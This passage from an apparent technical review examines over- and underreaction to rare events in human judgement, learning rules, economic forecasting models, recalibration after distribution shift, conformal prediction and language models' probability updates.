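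People may also fail to consider how likely conditions are to change. In 2005, Cade Massey and George Wu published experiments in which participants saw a series of coloured balls and estimated the chance that their source had switched. Some sources switched more often than others, and some colours were more reliable signals. Augenblick and colleagues summarise the result as people giving too much weight to the signal itself relative to the environment that produced it. Participants overreacted most often when conditions were stable and the signals were unreliable, and underreacted most often when conditions changed frequently and the signals were reliable.

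An engineer might triple the estimated chance of failure after any failure. For a stable machine with ten failures on record, the estimate should rise by only 10%, so tripling it gives an update ratio of about 11.5. For the machine that might have developed a lasting fault, the estimate should rise about ninefold, so tripling it gives an update ratio of only 0.5.

If people respond to real accidents as they did to coloured balls in the experiments, they will overreact to bad luck in a stable system and underreact to the first sign of a lasting change. The hidden-cannon experiment gives some reason for optimism, but its participants knew what kind of surprise to expect.

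### Explaining an event and predicting the next one

The reaction can also depend on which question people answer. In an experiment from *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), participants learned about imaginary firms that were either good or bad. Monthly share-price growth varied at random around an average of 100 for good firms and 0 for bad ones. After seeing one month's growth, participants estimated the chance that the firm was good. In a separate part, they predicted the next month's growth from the same information.

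A participant's estimate of the chance that a firm is good should be the same number as their prediction of its growth, so someone who thinks the chance is 70% should predict growth of 70. But participants underreacted in 61% of their estimates of the chance and overreacted in 24%, while they underreacted in 40% of their growth predictions and overreacted in 54%.

Much of the difference came from shortcuts. Participants left the prior unchanged in 30% of answers when estimating the chance that a firm was good, and in 22% when predicting growth. In another 20% of growth predictions they gave exactly 100 or 0, as if they knew what kind of firm it was, and in 12% they repeated the growth they had just seen. Fan and colleagues showed people their own estimates of the chance that the firm was good while they made their predictions, but this had little effect. The gap shrank when participants estimated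 growth in an earlier month instead of a future one.

The same thing could happen after a rare failure, although the experiment didn't include rare events. After one failure, the chance that the machine has developed a lasting fault should be 9%, and the chance that it fails the next day should be 1 in 100. If a manager asks whether the machine has the fault, an engineer might stick to the earlier figure of 1 in 1,000. If the manager asks for the chance of a failure tomorrow, the same engineer might assume the fault is there and answer 1 in 10.

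## What does one rare case do to a model trained on it?

How far a rare case moves a trained model depends on the learning rule and on how many times the case appears in the training data. Some rules multiply an estimate by a hundred after one event, while others change it by about as much as Bayes' rule requires.

### Two learning rules

Suppose a machine fails on 1 day in 10,000, and a learned estimator updates its estimate of that probability every day. The simplest rule is a running average, which moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each day's outcome. The outcome is 1 if the machine fails and 0 if it doesn't, and the fraction is called the step size.

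With a step size of 0.01, a failure raises an estimate of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. Each day without a failure then lowers it by 1%, so it returns to 1 in 10,000 after about 460 days. The next failure is 10,000 days away on average, so the estimate keeps falling, to about 1 in 50 billion after 2,000 days without a failure. Over a very long period the estimates average out to the true rate, but they are too low about 95% of the time and up to a hundred times too high soon after a failure. The doctors who judged a side effect by their last 200 patients had the same problem.

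A step size of 0.01 bases the estimate on roughly the last 100 days, which contain a hundredth of a failure on average. The rule therefore behaves like a prior with an effective event count of 0.01. In general, this count is the current estimate divided by the step size, so matching a prior with a count of ten would take a step size of 0.00001.

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter in the direction that improves the score on the latest case. If the parameter is the log-odds of failure and the score is logarithmic, the adjustment is the step size times the difference between the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a quiet day) and the estimated probability. With a step size of 0.1, a failure adds almost exactly 0.1 to the log-odds, which raises the odds by 10.5%. A Bayesian forecaster would make the same revision with a prior worth about 9.5 failures.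 Each quiet day lowers the log-odds by about 0.00001, and undoing the rise takes about 9,500 quiet days.

The running average adds a fixed amount to the probability, and that amount is far larger than 1 in 10,000, while gradient descent adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. With gradient descent, one event therefore raises any small estimate by the same 10.5%, even an estimate of 1 in a million.

However, that rise is too small if the prior is worth one event (an update ratio of 0.14) and too large if the record contains 100 events (a ratio of about 10). The gradient rule is also slow to correct a bad starting point. From even odds, it takes about 100,000 quiet days to reach 1 in 10,000, compared with about 850 for the running average.

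### Why a constant step never settles

With a constant step, the thousandth failure moves the estimate as much as the first, even if the rate is stable and the revisions should be shrinking. The gradient rule's estimate therefore keeps fluctuating around the true rate, with a typical error of about 22%. The running average's typical error is seven times the true rate.

A shrinking step size solves this problem. If the step size on day n is 1/n, the running average equals the ordinary average of all days so far, which approaches the true rate over time if that rate is stable.

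But a shrinking step responds slowly when the rate changes. Suppose the machine has run for a million days with 100 failures, and then its failure rate rises tenfold. Over the next 10,000 days there would be about ten failures, which would raise the ordinary average by only 9% but the gradient rule's estimate about 2.3-fold. After another million days at the new rate, the ordinary average would still be only a little over half the true rate. Choosing a step size therefore requires guessing how quickly the rate will change.

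### Repeating one case

A learning rule treats a second copy of a failure report the same as a second failure. If the gradient rule processes one failure 30 times in a row, its estimated odds of failure rise about 20-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The same repetition would raise the running average to 26%.

Repeating a rare event in the training data raises its estimated rate only if the ordinary days are repeated less often. Suppose a record of 10,000 days contains one failure. An estimator with one adjustable number, the daily failure rate, will still fit a rate of 1 in 10,000 after going through the whole record ten times. If only the day of the failure appears ten times, the best fit is about 1 in 1,000.

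Training a language model on one text can change what it writes about something else, because all its answers come from the same weights. When the model trains on a word, the push on that word's score is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave it, so the push ranges from near its maximum for a very unexpected word to near zero for an obvious one.

### Surprising texts and unrelated answers

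In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun, Aksitov and colleagues measured how far the effects of a single text spread. They used Google's Gemini model to write 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain facts to fantastical stories, falsehoods and scrambled words. Each contained one of 12 keywords, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" or "ramen".

The researchers tested each text separately. While a model was training on ordinary material in batches of eight examples, they replaced one example in each batch with the text, usually for 20 to 40 batches in a row. One text about hurricanes claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also gave vermilion as a colour for sand, polluted water and human skin.

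Sun and colleagues call this spread priming. To measure it, they gave the model openings that shared the theme but were otherwise unrelated, such as a sentence about the typical colour of sand. For each opening, they divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, then averaged the ratios to get a score, where one means no change.

Of eight ways tried to predict the score before training, the best was the probability that the model gave the keyword in its original text. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to spread to other answers, while more probable ones spread very little. The same threshold appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Keywords spread much less to openings on other themes, and the link between low probability and spread was much weaker when the text was in the prompt instead of the training data.

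One possible explanation is that a model has to change more to learn a surprising word. Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to near certainty takes a much larger change than raising it from 1 in 10. The spread grew along with the model's memory of the text in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama. Sun and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism.

Two methods reduced the spread. The first was to rewrite the text so that the keyword was less surprising. For example, the new version describes a ripe banana as bright red-orange before calling it vermilion. For the 48 texts with the most spread, this lowered the score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. The second was to cancel the largest 8% of the changes to the model's weights after training. In PaLM 2 this cut the score by a median of 96%, while the model still retained the text and predicted Wikipedia articles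 as well as before.

These results are only indirect evidence about overreaction to a rare event, because most runs repeated the text 20 to 40 times, which has much the same effect on training as 20 to 40 separate cases. But when one copy appeared in every 20 batches, the link between surprise and spread was clear after only three copies.

The study also measured how likely a model was to use a word, not its estimate of how often an event happens. A keyword whose probability rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 scores 100, although the model will still almost never use it. A comparable experiment on event frequencies would train a model on reports of a plane crash and then ask it for the yearly crash rate.

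### Mentions and events

Even without deliberate repetition, one disaster can appear in training data thousands of times because many people write about it. Suppose one kind of accident happens 1,000 times a year and gets one article each time, while another happens once a year and gets 2,000 articles. The second kind is 1,000 times rarer but has twice as many articles. A language model could predict this text perfectly, but anyone who treated its word probabilities as accident rates would get the ratio between the two wrong by a factor of 2,000.

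Researchers call this mismatch reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats Gordon and Van Durme's example that news reports mention plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common. People can also under-report very ordinary facts, such as that grass is green.

Coverage also depends on where an event happens. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites an estimate that a disaster in Africa may need 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage on US television news. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) reports that about 46% of the landslides in German news were in the Global North, compared with 14% and 24% in two international records.

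*Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* suggests helping readers by giving each piece of evidence space in proportion to its sample size. If one person whose dandruff cleared up got one page, a study of 100 people would get 100. A developer could do the same with training data by giving all the reports of one accident the combined weight of a single report. This would correct for repetition but wouldn't add the accidents that nobody reported.

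It is less clear how much language models inherit this bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests it may be why models have more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones than recognising impossible ones. Text over-represents unlikely events but hardly mentions impossible ones. But Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked large models such as PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects, and concluded in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that very large models can overcome some of the reporting bias that smaller ones amplify. A model can also learn accident rates from texts that state them, so its answers need not reflect how often each kind of accident is mentioned.

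The closest direct evidence concerns people, places and things rather than events. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) studied the OLMo models, whose training data is public. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), then asked the models which of two was more popular. The larger model's rankings correlated with the number of mentions at 0.80 on average. Wikipedia page views, which the researchers used to measure real popularity, correlated with mentions at 0.76.

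Among the least-mentioned items, the correlation with mentions was 0.31 for the model's rankings and 0.10 for page views. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow mentions more closely than real popularity, but they give no correlation between those judgements and page views, so the comparison is incomplete. Mentions are also a reasonable clue to popularity, but not to accident rates. The researchers leave events to future work.

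None of these studies varied the number of reports about one event in a model's training data and then asked the model how often such events happen. It therefore remains unclear whether heavy coverage of one disaster makes a language model overestimate how common such disasters are.

### Re-estimating crisis risk after 2008

The effect of one extreme episode is easier to study in economic models, because they produce explicit probabilities. In *The Tail that Wags the Economy*, Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran (2015) calculated how the financial crisis should have changed the probabilities estimated by people who learn only from past data. Each year, the people in their model use US data from 1950 onwards to re-estimate the probability of every size of shock to the value of business capital. They do this with a kernel density estimator, which places a small bell curve on each past observation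 and averages the curves.

With data up to 2007, the estimated chance of losing more than 10% of capital in a year was almost zero. Adding 2008 and 2009 raised it to about 2.5%. Despite the large jump, the new estimate is more reasonable than the old one. It is about what simple counting would give, since one year is 1.7% of a 60-year record and two years are 3.3%. After 58 years without such a loss, Jeffreys' prior would already have given a chance of about 1 in 118.

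The new estimate should also last, because an ordinary year provides little evidence about extreme losses and the crisis stays in the record. By simple counting, 30 more years without a crisis would lower the estimate only from 2.5% to about 1.7%. In the economic model, the higher estimate discourages investment and reduces output by about 11% in the long run. Actual US output was about 12% below its earlier trend in 2014. If the people in the model know the true probabilities from the start, the economy recovers. The similarity between the modeled and actual declines doesn't rule out other causes of the slow recovery, and Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge that rising credit costs and share prices also fit other explanations.

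Stock option prices suggest that real investors made a smaller proportional revision than the model did. The prices imply that the probability of shares returning at least 30 percentage points less than expected averaged 9.3% from 1990 to 2007 and 11.2% from 2010 to 2015. This increase of 1.9 points is close to the model's 1.6, but the model started from zero. Investors' dislike of losses inflates both the 9.3% and the 11.2%.

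Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether a longer memory would have reduced the reaction. They created an artificial record back to 1890, with a crash in 1929 and 1930 as bad as the one in 2008 and 2009. The later crash still had a large and lasting effect, only slightly smaller than without the added history. When they reduced the weight of old data by 1% a year, this small difference almost disappeared.

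Such discounting is essentially a running average with a step size of 0.01, which has a memory of about 100 observations. For the machine that fails on 1 day in 10,000, 100 daily observations contain an average of 0.01 failures. For a crisis that happens once in 60 years, 100 yearly observations contain an average of about 1.7 crises, so the same step size is far less extreme.

The kernel estimator adds probability mainly near the new observation, but a model with a fixed shape can also change its estimates far from it. Suppose 58 past shocks have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and then a shock of −5 arrives. Refitting a normal distribution raises the estimated chance of a shock below −4 about 15-fold, but only to 0.05%, far below the 1.7% given by counting. The estimated chance of a shock above +4 rises about ninefold, so a crash makes an extreme boom seem more likely too.

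When a model allows more flexible distribution shapes, its probability estimates can change a lot without any extreme event. Veldkamp (2019), in *Beliefs, Tail Risk, and Secular Stagnation*, explains that a fairly ordinary observation can slightly change the estimated skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. A small change in skewness can double or triple the estimated chance of a disaster. This looks like overreaction to an observer, even if the forecaster has followed Bayes' rule.

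### The extreme months of 2020

In spring 2020, a few months of data were extreme enough to ruin standard economic forecasts. US unemployment rose by about 10 percentage points in April, roughly 100 times its usual monthly change. Many economists forecast with a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each of several quantities from the recent values of all of them. The usual fitting method minimises squared errors, so a shock 70 times the normal size counts as much as 4,900 ordinary ones.

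In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) fitted a model to fewer than 400 monthly observations. They let the typical size of shocks differ in March, April and May 2020, and estimated that it was about 17, 70 and 20 times the usual size. They divided each month's data by its multiple before fitting, which stopped these months from dominating the results. When they instead treated the three months as ordinary data, the model predicted that the effects of a shock would grow without limit.

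Leaving the months out gave almost the same estimated relationships as Lenza and Primiceri's method. But they argued that it made forecasts far too confident, because the model then assumed that shocks would immediately return to their normal size.

Schorfheide and Song defended leaving the pandemic data out in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2021). At the end of May 2020, their model fitted to all the data predicted that GDP would be more than 40% below its pre-pandemic level at the end of the year. The same kind of model fitted only to data up to January predicted a fall of about 20%. Both forecasts were much too pessimistic, as GDP returned to its pre-pandemic level during 2021.

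Even with the extreme months excluded from the fitting, the model still started its forecast from the collapsed economy of April 2020 and projected that the shock would fade as slowly as earlier ones had. From July onwards, however, its forecasts were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters. Schorfheide and Song recommend leaving March to June 2020 out of the fitting and using the later data.

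Schorfheide and Song also tested Lenza and Primiceri's method on forecasts made in 2021. The central forecasts were similar, but the ranges around them were much wider, and they call these ranges unreasonable in hindsight. The estimated size of shocks had fallen too slowly. In Lenza and Primiceri's original work, which used data only up to May 2020, the rate at which shocks would shrink came entirely from a prior assumption. The published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), says that leaving out the data "may underestimate uncertainty", where the earlier version said "vastly underestimates".

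The two sides therefore agree that the extreme months shouldn't get full weight when the model is fitted, and disagree mainly about how uncertain the forecasts should be. *Pandemic Priors* falls between them, finding that the best prior discounts most, but not all, of the information from those months. Schorfheide and Song add that if the pandemic permanently changed how the economy works, forecasters should keep the recent data and perhaps give less weight to the older data.

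### Filters that resist outliers

Economists knew when the pandemic began, so they could treat those months separately. An outlier-robust filter does this automatically by giving less weight to any observation far from its prediction. Its weakness is that the first observation after a lasting change can look exactly like an outlier.

Suppose a filter tracks a quantity that has been steady at 0, and normally moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new reading. One robust version treats any gap between the reading and the estimate larger than 3 as 3. Another ignores readings more than 5 away from the estimate. The table compares their responses to a single false reading of 10 and to a permanent change from 0 to 10.

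| Filter | Error after one false reading | Readings needed to get halfway after a permanent change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 4 |
| Limits the gap to 3 | 0.6 | 9 |
| Ignores gaps above 5 | 0 | Never gets there |

Economists have long used rules like the last one. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) describes a common rule that discards observations beyond ten times the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. Applied to 126 US economic series, the rule would discard the April 2020 figures for 40 of them. Forty separate measurement errors in the same month are hardly plausible, so here the rule would discard evidence of a real event.

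Other methods keep the outlier but limit its influence. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023) describes models in which shocks occasionally have a standard deviation 2 to 20 times larger than normal. These models treat an extreme month as a temporary spike in volatility. Standard models of changing volatility treat any increase as lasting, so their forecasts remain too uncertain for a long time. *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* (2022) finds that allowing for outliers is useful even for data from before the pandemic. But if shocks have become permanently larger, a model that allows for outliers will at first understate the uncertainty in its forecasts.

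Models built from decision trees can put extreme observations on a branch of their own. According to *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* (2020), this leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and is one reason a tree-based model estimated current GDP growth better than a linear one around the start of the pandemic. That branch depends on only a few observations, so its predictions are very uncertain.

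Discarding outliers doesn't work for data on whether a rare event happened. Suppose a machine's log has a 1 for each day it failed and a 0 for every other day. If it failed on fewer than a quarter of days, both quartiles are 0, and so is the interquartile range. The standard rule discards any value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the quartiles, so it would discard every failure and leave an estimated failure rate of zero.

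A filter for rare events has to limit the size of each revision instead, which can make it too slow. For the machine that might have developed a lasting fault, two failures in a row should raise the forecast from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 11. A filter that could at most double the forecast after each failure would need seven failures to reach 1 in 11.

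## Why do probabilities go wrong after conditions change, and can the repair overreact?

A trained model's probabilities reflect the conditions that produced its training data. When those conditions change, which researchers call distribution shift, a well-calibrated model can become badly calibrated even though the model itself hasn't changed. Developers usually repair the probabilities with recent data. If the event is rare, that data may contain one event or none, and the repair can introduce more error than the shift did.

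### Three kinds of change

Suppose a model reads a machine's sensors and gives the chance that the machine will fail this month.

In label shift, only the base rate changes. For example, failures become more common, but failing and healthy machines each give the same readings as before. If the share of machines that fail rises from 0.1% to 1%, a machine that the model scores at 5% now has a 35% chance of failing. Every score is too low, although the model still ranks the machines as well as before.

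In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of the outcome for each input stays the same. Suppose half the machines are new, with a 1% chance of failing, and half are old, with a 3% chance. If the fleet ages until 90% of it is old, the average chance of failure rises from 2% to 2.8%, but the scores of 1% and 3% are still right. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, calls this shift "rather benign in principle" because the model needs no correction. In practice, the model may receive inputs that were rare in its training data and give poor estimates for them.

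In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. For example, a new lubricant might make healthy machines run hotter, so a high temperature is no longer a sign of impending failure. Some scores are then too high and others may be too low, and no single adjustment fixes them all.

Engineers can't tell from the overall failure rate which change has happened. If they mistook the ageing fleet for label shift, they would raise a score of 3%, which was already correct, to 4.2%. Tasche shows that many different adjustments can make a model's scores match a new base rate, and that the right one depends on the kind of shift.

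### A sepsis model in use

Hundreds of US hospitals have used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed it using records from three health systems. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. They judged that the model ranked patients poorly and was poorly calibrated.

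A different base rate can't explain all of this. The AUC, the usual measure of ranking, is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. Tasche notes that label shift, in which only the base rate changes, leaves the AUC unchanged. Something else must therefore have differed, such as the patients, the way hospitals recorded their data or the definition of sepsis.

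COVID-19 then changed conditions suddenly. In a later study of 24 hospitals, Wong and other colleagues found that the model's daily alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Some of those alerts may have been correct, since the remaining patients were sicker and COVID-19 can cause sepsis. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020.

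### How well do repairs transfer?

Language models that grade other models' answers have similar problems. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked 13 such judges for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight kinds of task including mathematics, summaries and code. They fitted a correction to a judge's scores on one task and tested it on another, 1,176 times in all.

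In the main set of 448 tests, the eight judges were small models, with at most about 7 billion parameters. Their uncorrected scores had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always assigning 50%. A correction fitted on the original task did harm in 34% of cases, while a simpler correction fitted to just 16 labelled answers from the new task did harm in 9%. The difference in accuracy between the two tasks predicted failures poorly. Its correlation with them was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and fell to 0.09 for answers written by a second model.

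Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled data without making assumptions about how the task has changed. For example, if two tasks look identical without labels, but 25% of answers are correct in one and 75% in the other, any score will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

Sixteen labeled cases can help a great deal when the outcome is common, but if an event occurs in 0.1% of cases, a sample of 16 will contain no events 98% of the time.

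### Correcting scores for a new base rate

Under label shift, there is an exact correction. If the base rate was p in training and is now q, then

corrected odds = original odds × [q/(1−q)] ÷ [p/(1−p)].

The formula replaces the old base rate with the new one by adding the same amount to the log-odds of every score. Tasche reports that this method is popular in credit risk management, where banks often know roughly what share of borrowers will default but not which ones.

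The correction can overreact when q, the new rate, is estimated from very few events. Suppose the old rate was 0.1%, and the last 100 cases contain one event. If engineers take the new rate to be 1%, the formula multiplies the odds of every score by about 10, so a score of 5% becomes 35%. If the system raises an alarm at 20%, it will now raise one for any case the original model scored above 2.4%.

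One event in 100 cases is weak evidence for such a large change, because it is only about four times as probable at a rate of 1% as at 0.1%. If the engineers had thought there was a 1% chance that the rate had risen tenfold, they should now think the chance is 4%.

They can keep the old rate as a prior instead of discarding it. If they give it the weight of 10,000 cases, it contributes ten events, and the new estimate is 11 events in 10,100 cases, or 0.109%. The score of 5% then becomes 5.4%. The first correction had an update ratio of 27 relative to this one.

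| Weight given to the old rate | New base rate | A score of 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 35% |
| 1,000 cases (one event) | 0.18% | 8.7% |
| 10,000 cases (ten events) | 0.109% | 5.4% |

Using only recent cases can also cause an underreaction. If the true rate stays at 0.1%, about 90% of batches of 100 cases contain no events. The rate estimated from such a batch is zero, and the formula then turns every score into zero, however alarming the sensor readings are.

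But a heavy prior is slow to respond when the rate really has changed. Suppose the rate has risen to 1%, and the next 1,000 cases contain ten events. If the prior gives the old rate the weight of 10,000 cases, the correction raises a score of 5% to only 8.7%, when it should be 35%. Ten events in 1,000 cases are over a million times as probable at the new rate as at the old one. No fixed weight works well both when the rate is stable and when it suddenly changes, so engineers who suspect a sudden change should give that possibility its own probability, as changepoint methods do.

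Another option is to learn the prior's weight from the data. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) does this with a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to more than two classes. Hu and Barria estimate the prior and the new base rates together, and find a trade-off between how quickly the online version settles and how accurate its estimates are.

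### Prediction sets that widen after a miss

Some methods adjust a model's stated uncertainty without identifying what has changed. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) uses prediction sets, ranges or lists of outcomes that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. To build a set that misses the true outcome 1% of the time, the method finds the distance within which 99% of past outcomes fell from their predictions. It then includes every outcome within that distance of the new prediction.

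After a shift, these sets may miss too often. The method therefore keeps an adjustable miss level, which starts at the target, and updates it after every round:

new level = old level + step size × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set failed to contain the outcome and 0 if it succeeded. A lower level gives wider sets.

With a target miss rate of 1% and a step size of 0.05, one miss lowers the level from 0.01 to −0.0395. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) explains that the set includes every possible outcome when the level is zero or below. Such a set is never wrong, but it is useless. Each successful round raises the level by only 0.0005, so the sets stay that way for 80 rounds.

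The problem continues after the start. Even in the best case, where the miss level always equals the true chance of a miss, in the long run the sets will include everything in over 40% of rounds and miss about 1.8% of the time in the others. The average miss rate is 1%, as promised, but the chance of a miss in any given round is rarely close to 1%.

Gibbs and Candès used a target of 10% and a step size of 0.005, so one miss lowers the level only from 10% to 9.55%, and nine successful rounds undo the change. The method overreacts when the step size is larger than the target miss rate. The running average for rare failures overreacted for the same reason.

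Gibbs and Candès prove that the average miss rate approaches the target whatever the data are like, but the guarantee takes longer to become useful when the step is smaller. For a 1% target, the average is guaranteed to be within one percentage point of the target after about 2,100 rounds with a step of 0.05, and after about 20,000 with a step of 0.005.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. It kept two-year average miss rates close to 10% for all of them, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when sets with a fixed level missed far too often. But a 10% target means about 25 misses in a year of trading, so these results are little evidence of how the method handles one rare miss.

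For a rare yes-or-no event, prediction sets can meet the guarantee without ever warning of the event. If a machine fails on 1 day in 1,000, a set that contains only "no failure" every day misses 0.1% of the time, well within a 1% limit on misses.

### Steps that shrink

In *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove that the method with a constant step keeps returning to sets that include everything and sets that include nothing, even if conditions never change. They recommend a step that shrinks over time, and show that on stable data the chance of a miss then approaches the target in each round, not just on average.

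They compared a constant step of 0.05 with a shrinking one on 45,312 hourly measurements of electricity demand in Australia and on 50,000 photographs. Both versions soon reached the right average miss rate, but the width of the sets varied much more with the constant step.

A common check on such methods, the average miss rate over recent rounds, can reward overreaction when used alone. It would have favoured the constant step, whose miss rate over windows of 1,000 rounds stayed closer to the target than the shrinking step's did. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the constant step did this by overcorrecting. After a few misses in a row, which can happen by chance, it made the sets so wide that another miss was impossible.

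As with the running average, a shrinking step responds slowly to a real change. This version of the method directly adjusts the permitted distance from the prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose conditions change after 10,000 rounds and the distance needs to grow by 0.2. That takes 5 misses in a row with the constant step and about 56 with the shrinking step, which is about 0.004 by then. After a million rounds, the shrinking step would need nearly 900.

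Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest increasing the step size again whenever the data appear to have shifted. The long-run guarantee still holds if the step size isn't increased too often. However, a single rare event seldom shows whether the data have shifted.

### Tracking the base rate case by case

*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) updates the estimated base rate after every case, without waiting for the outcomes. The method estimates the rate from the model's scores and from how many of the last 100 cases looked more like the rare class than the common one. It assumes pure label shift and a model that was well calibrated to begin with.

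Alsulaimawi tested the method on tables of medical, biological and financial data, making the rare class up to four times more or less common than in training. The measure was the F1 score, which is high only if a model catches most rare cases and raises few false alarms. On mammography data with the rare class four times rarer, the method scored 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the best existing correction and 0.28 for an uncorrected network. When the rare class was as common as in training, the method beat the best alternatives by only about 1 to 3 points. When the original model was badly calibrated, the method did worse than an older correction.

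To prevent overreaction, the method limits each change in the estimated base rate to 2 percentage points. In the main tracking test, the true rate jumped from 3% to 12%, and the estimate took 30 to 50 cases to catch up. At the new rate, those cases would contain about four to six events.

The limit gives much less protection when the base rate is 0.1%. In Alsulaimawi's algorithm as written, one case that strongly resembles the rare class moves the estimate by the full 2 points, to 2.1%, a 21-fold rise. The next case with an original score of 5% would then be adjusted to 53%. The method's stability proof doesn't cover this setting, because it assumes that the limit is smaller than the base rate. A limit on the change in log-odds would suit rare events better.

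*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) also assumes label shift and a fairly accurate model. Its method first counts the classes among the cases the model is most confident about. It then works through the less confident cases, correcting each one with the base rates counted so far and adding its most likely class to the count.

They tested it on photographs of ten kinds of object and on handwritten digits, with 50 random shifts at each level of severity. With suitable calibration beforehand, the method estimated the new rates more accurately than the leading alternatives, in some cases with about half the squared error. But better estimates of the rates didn't reliably produce better classifications. Under the most extreme shifts, where some classes had disappeared, correcting the scores slightly raised overall accuracy, but the model missed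 more of the rare cases, which significantly lowered the average share of each class that it recognised.

The method can underreact to a rare class. If the class doesn't appear among the confident cases, its count is zero, and the correction multiplies every later score for it by zero, so it can never be counted. A small prior count for each class would prevent this.

### Recalibrating without assumptions

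Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*, make no assumption about what has changed. Their method adjusts an existing model's forecast in each round, before the outcome is known. They prove that the adjusted forecasts become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes while adding very little to the model's Brier score.

In their main test, a network distinguished cats from dogs in 2,000 images, shown repeatedly for 200,000 rounds. Halfway through, the researchers began flipping each label with a probability of 20%. The average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies was 0.154 for the original network and 0.012 after recalibration. The base-rate formula couldn't have helped, because the flips changed the relationship between images and labels but still left half the labels "cat" and half "dog".

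This generality requires a lot of data. The number of rounds needed grows as the inverse cube of the permitted calibration error, so reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. Hu and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it must also protect the Brier score this closely. For an event with a rate of 0.001, even the smaller error is too large to be useful, since a forecaster who always said zero would achieve it.

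None of these 2026 experiments shows what a method does after a single rare event. Hu and colleagues used two equally common classes, and Zhang and colleagues estimated the rates from whole batches of images, leaving streams of data to future work. Alsulaimawi came closest, because one of the biological datasets has only about 50 rare cases among 1,484, and the test sets in which the rare class was made four times rarer probably contained very few. But the published scores average classification performance over ten random splits and don't measure how far each event moved the estimated rate.

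## Do language models overreact to one observation in a prompt?

Language models overreact to some observations in a prompt and underreact to others, depending on the model, the kind of evidence and how researchers measure the model's probabilities. Researchers have to measure how far an observation moves a model's estimate because, unlike a running average, a language model has no written formula that lets them calculate this in advance.

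### Estimating the bias of a coin

Coin flips are a convenient test because, once the tester has chosen a prior, Bayes' rule gives an exact answer after every flip. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 prompts like "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. With no earlier flips in the prompt, every model gave "heads" the higher probability.

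Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on the models' predictions. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the stated bias. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better, especially for coins that always land on the same side. Showing the models example flips had more effect than stating the bias. Three flips improved the predictions significantly, although even 100 didn't bring them fully into line with the true bias. Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from wrong priors and that the updating was broadly Bayesian.

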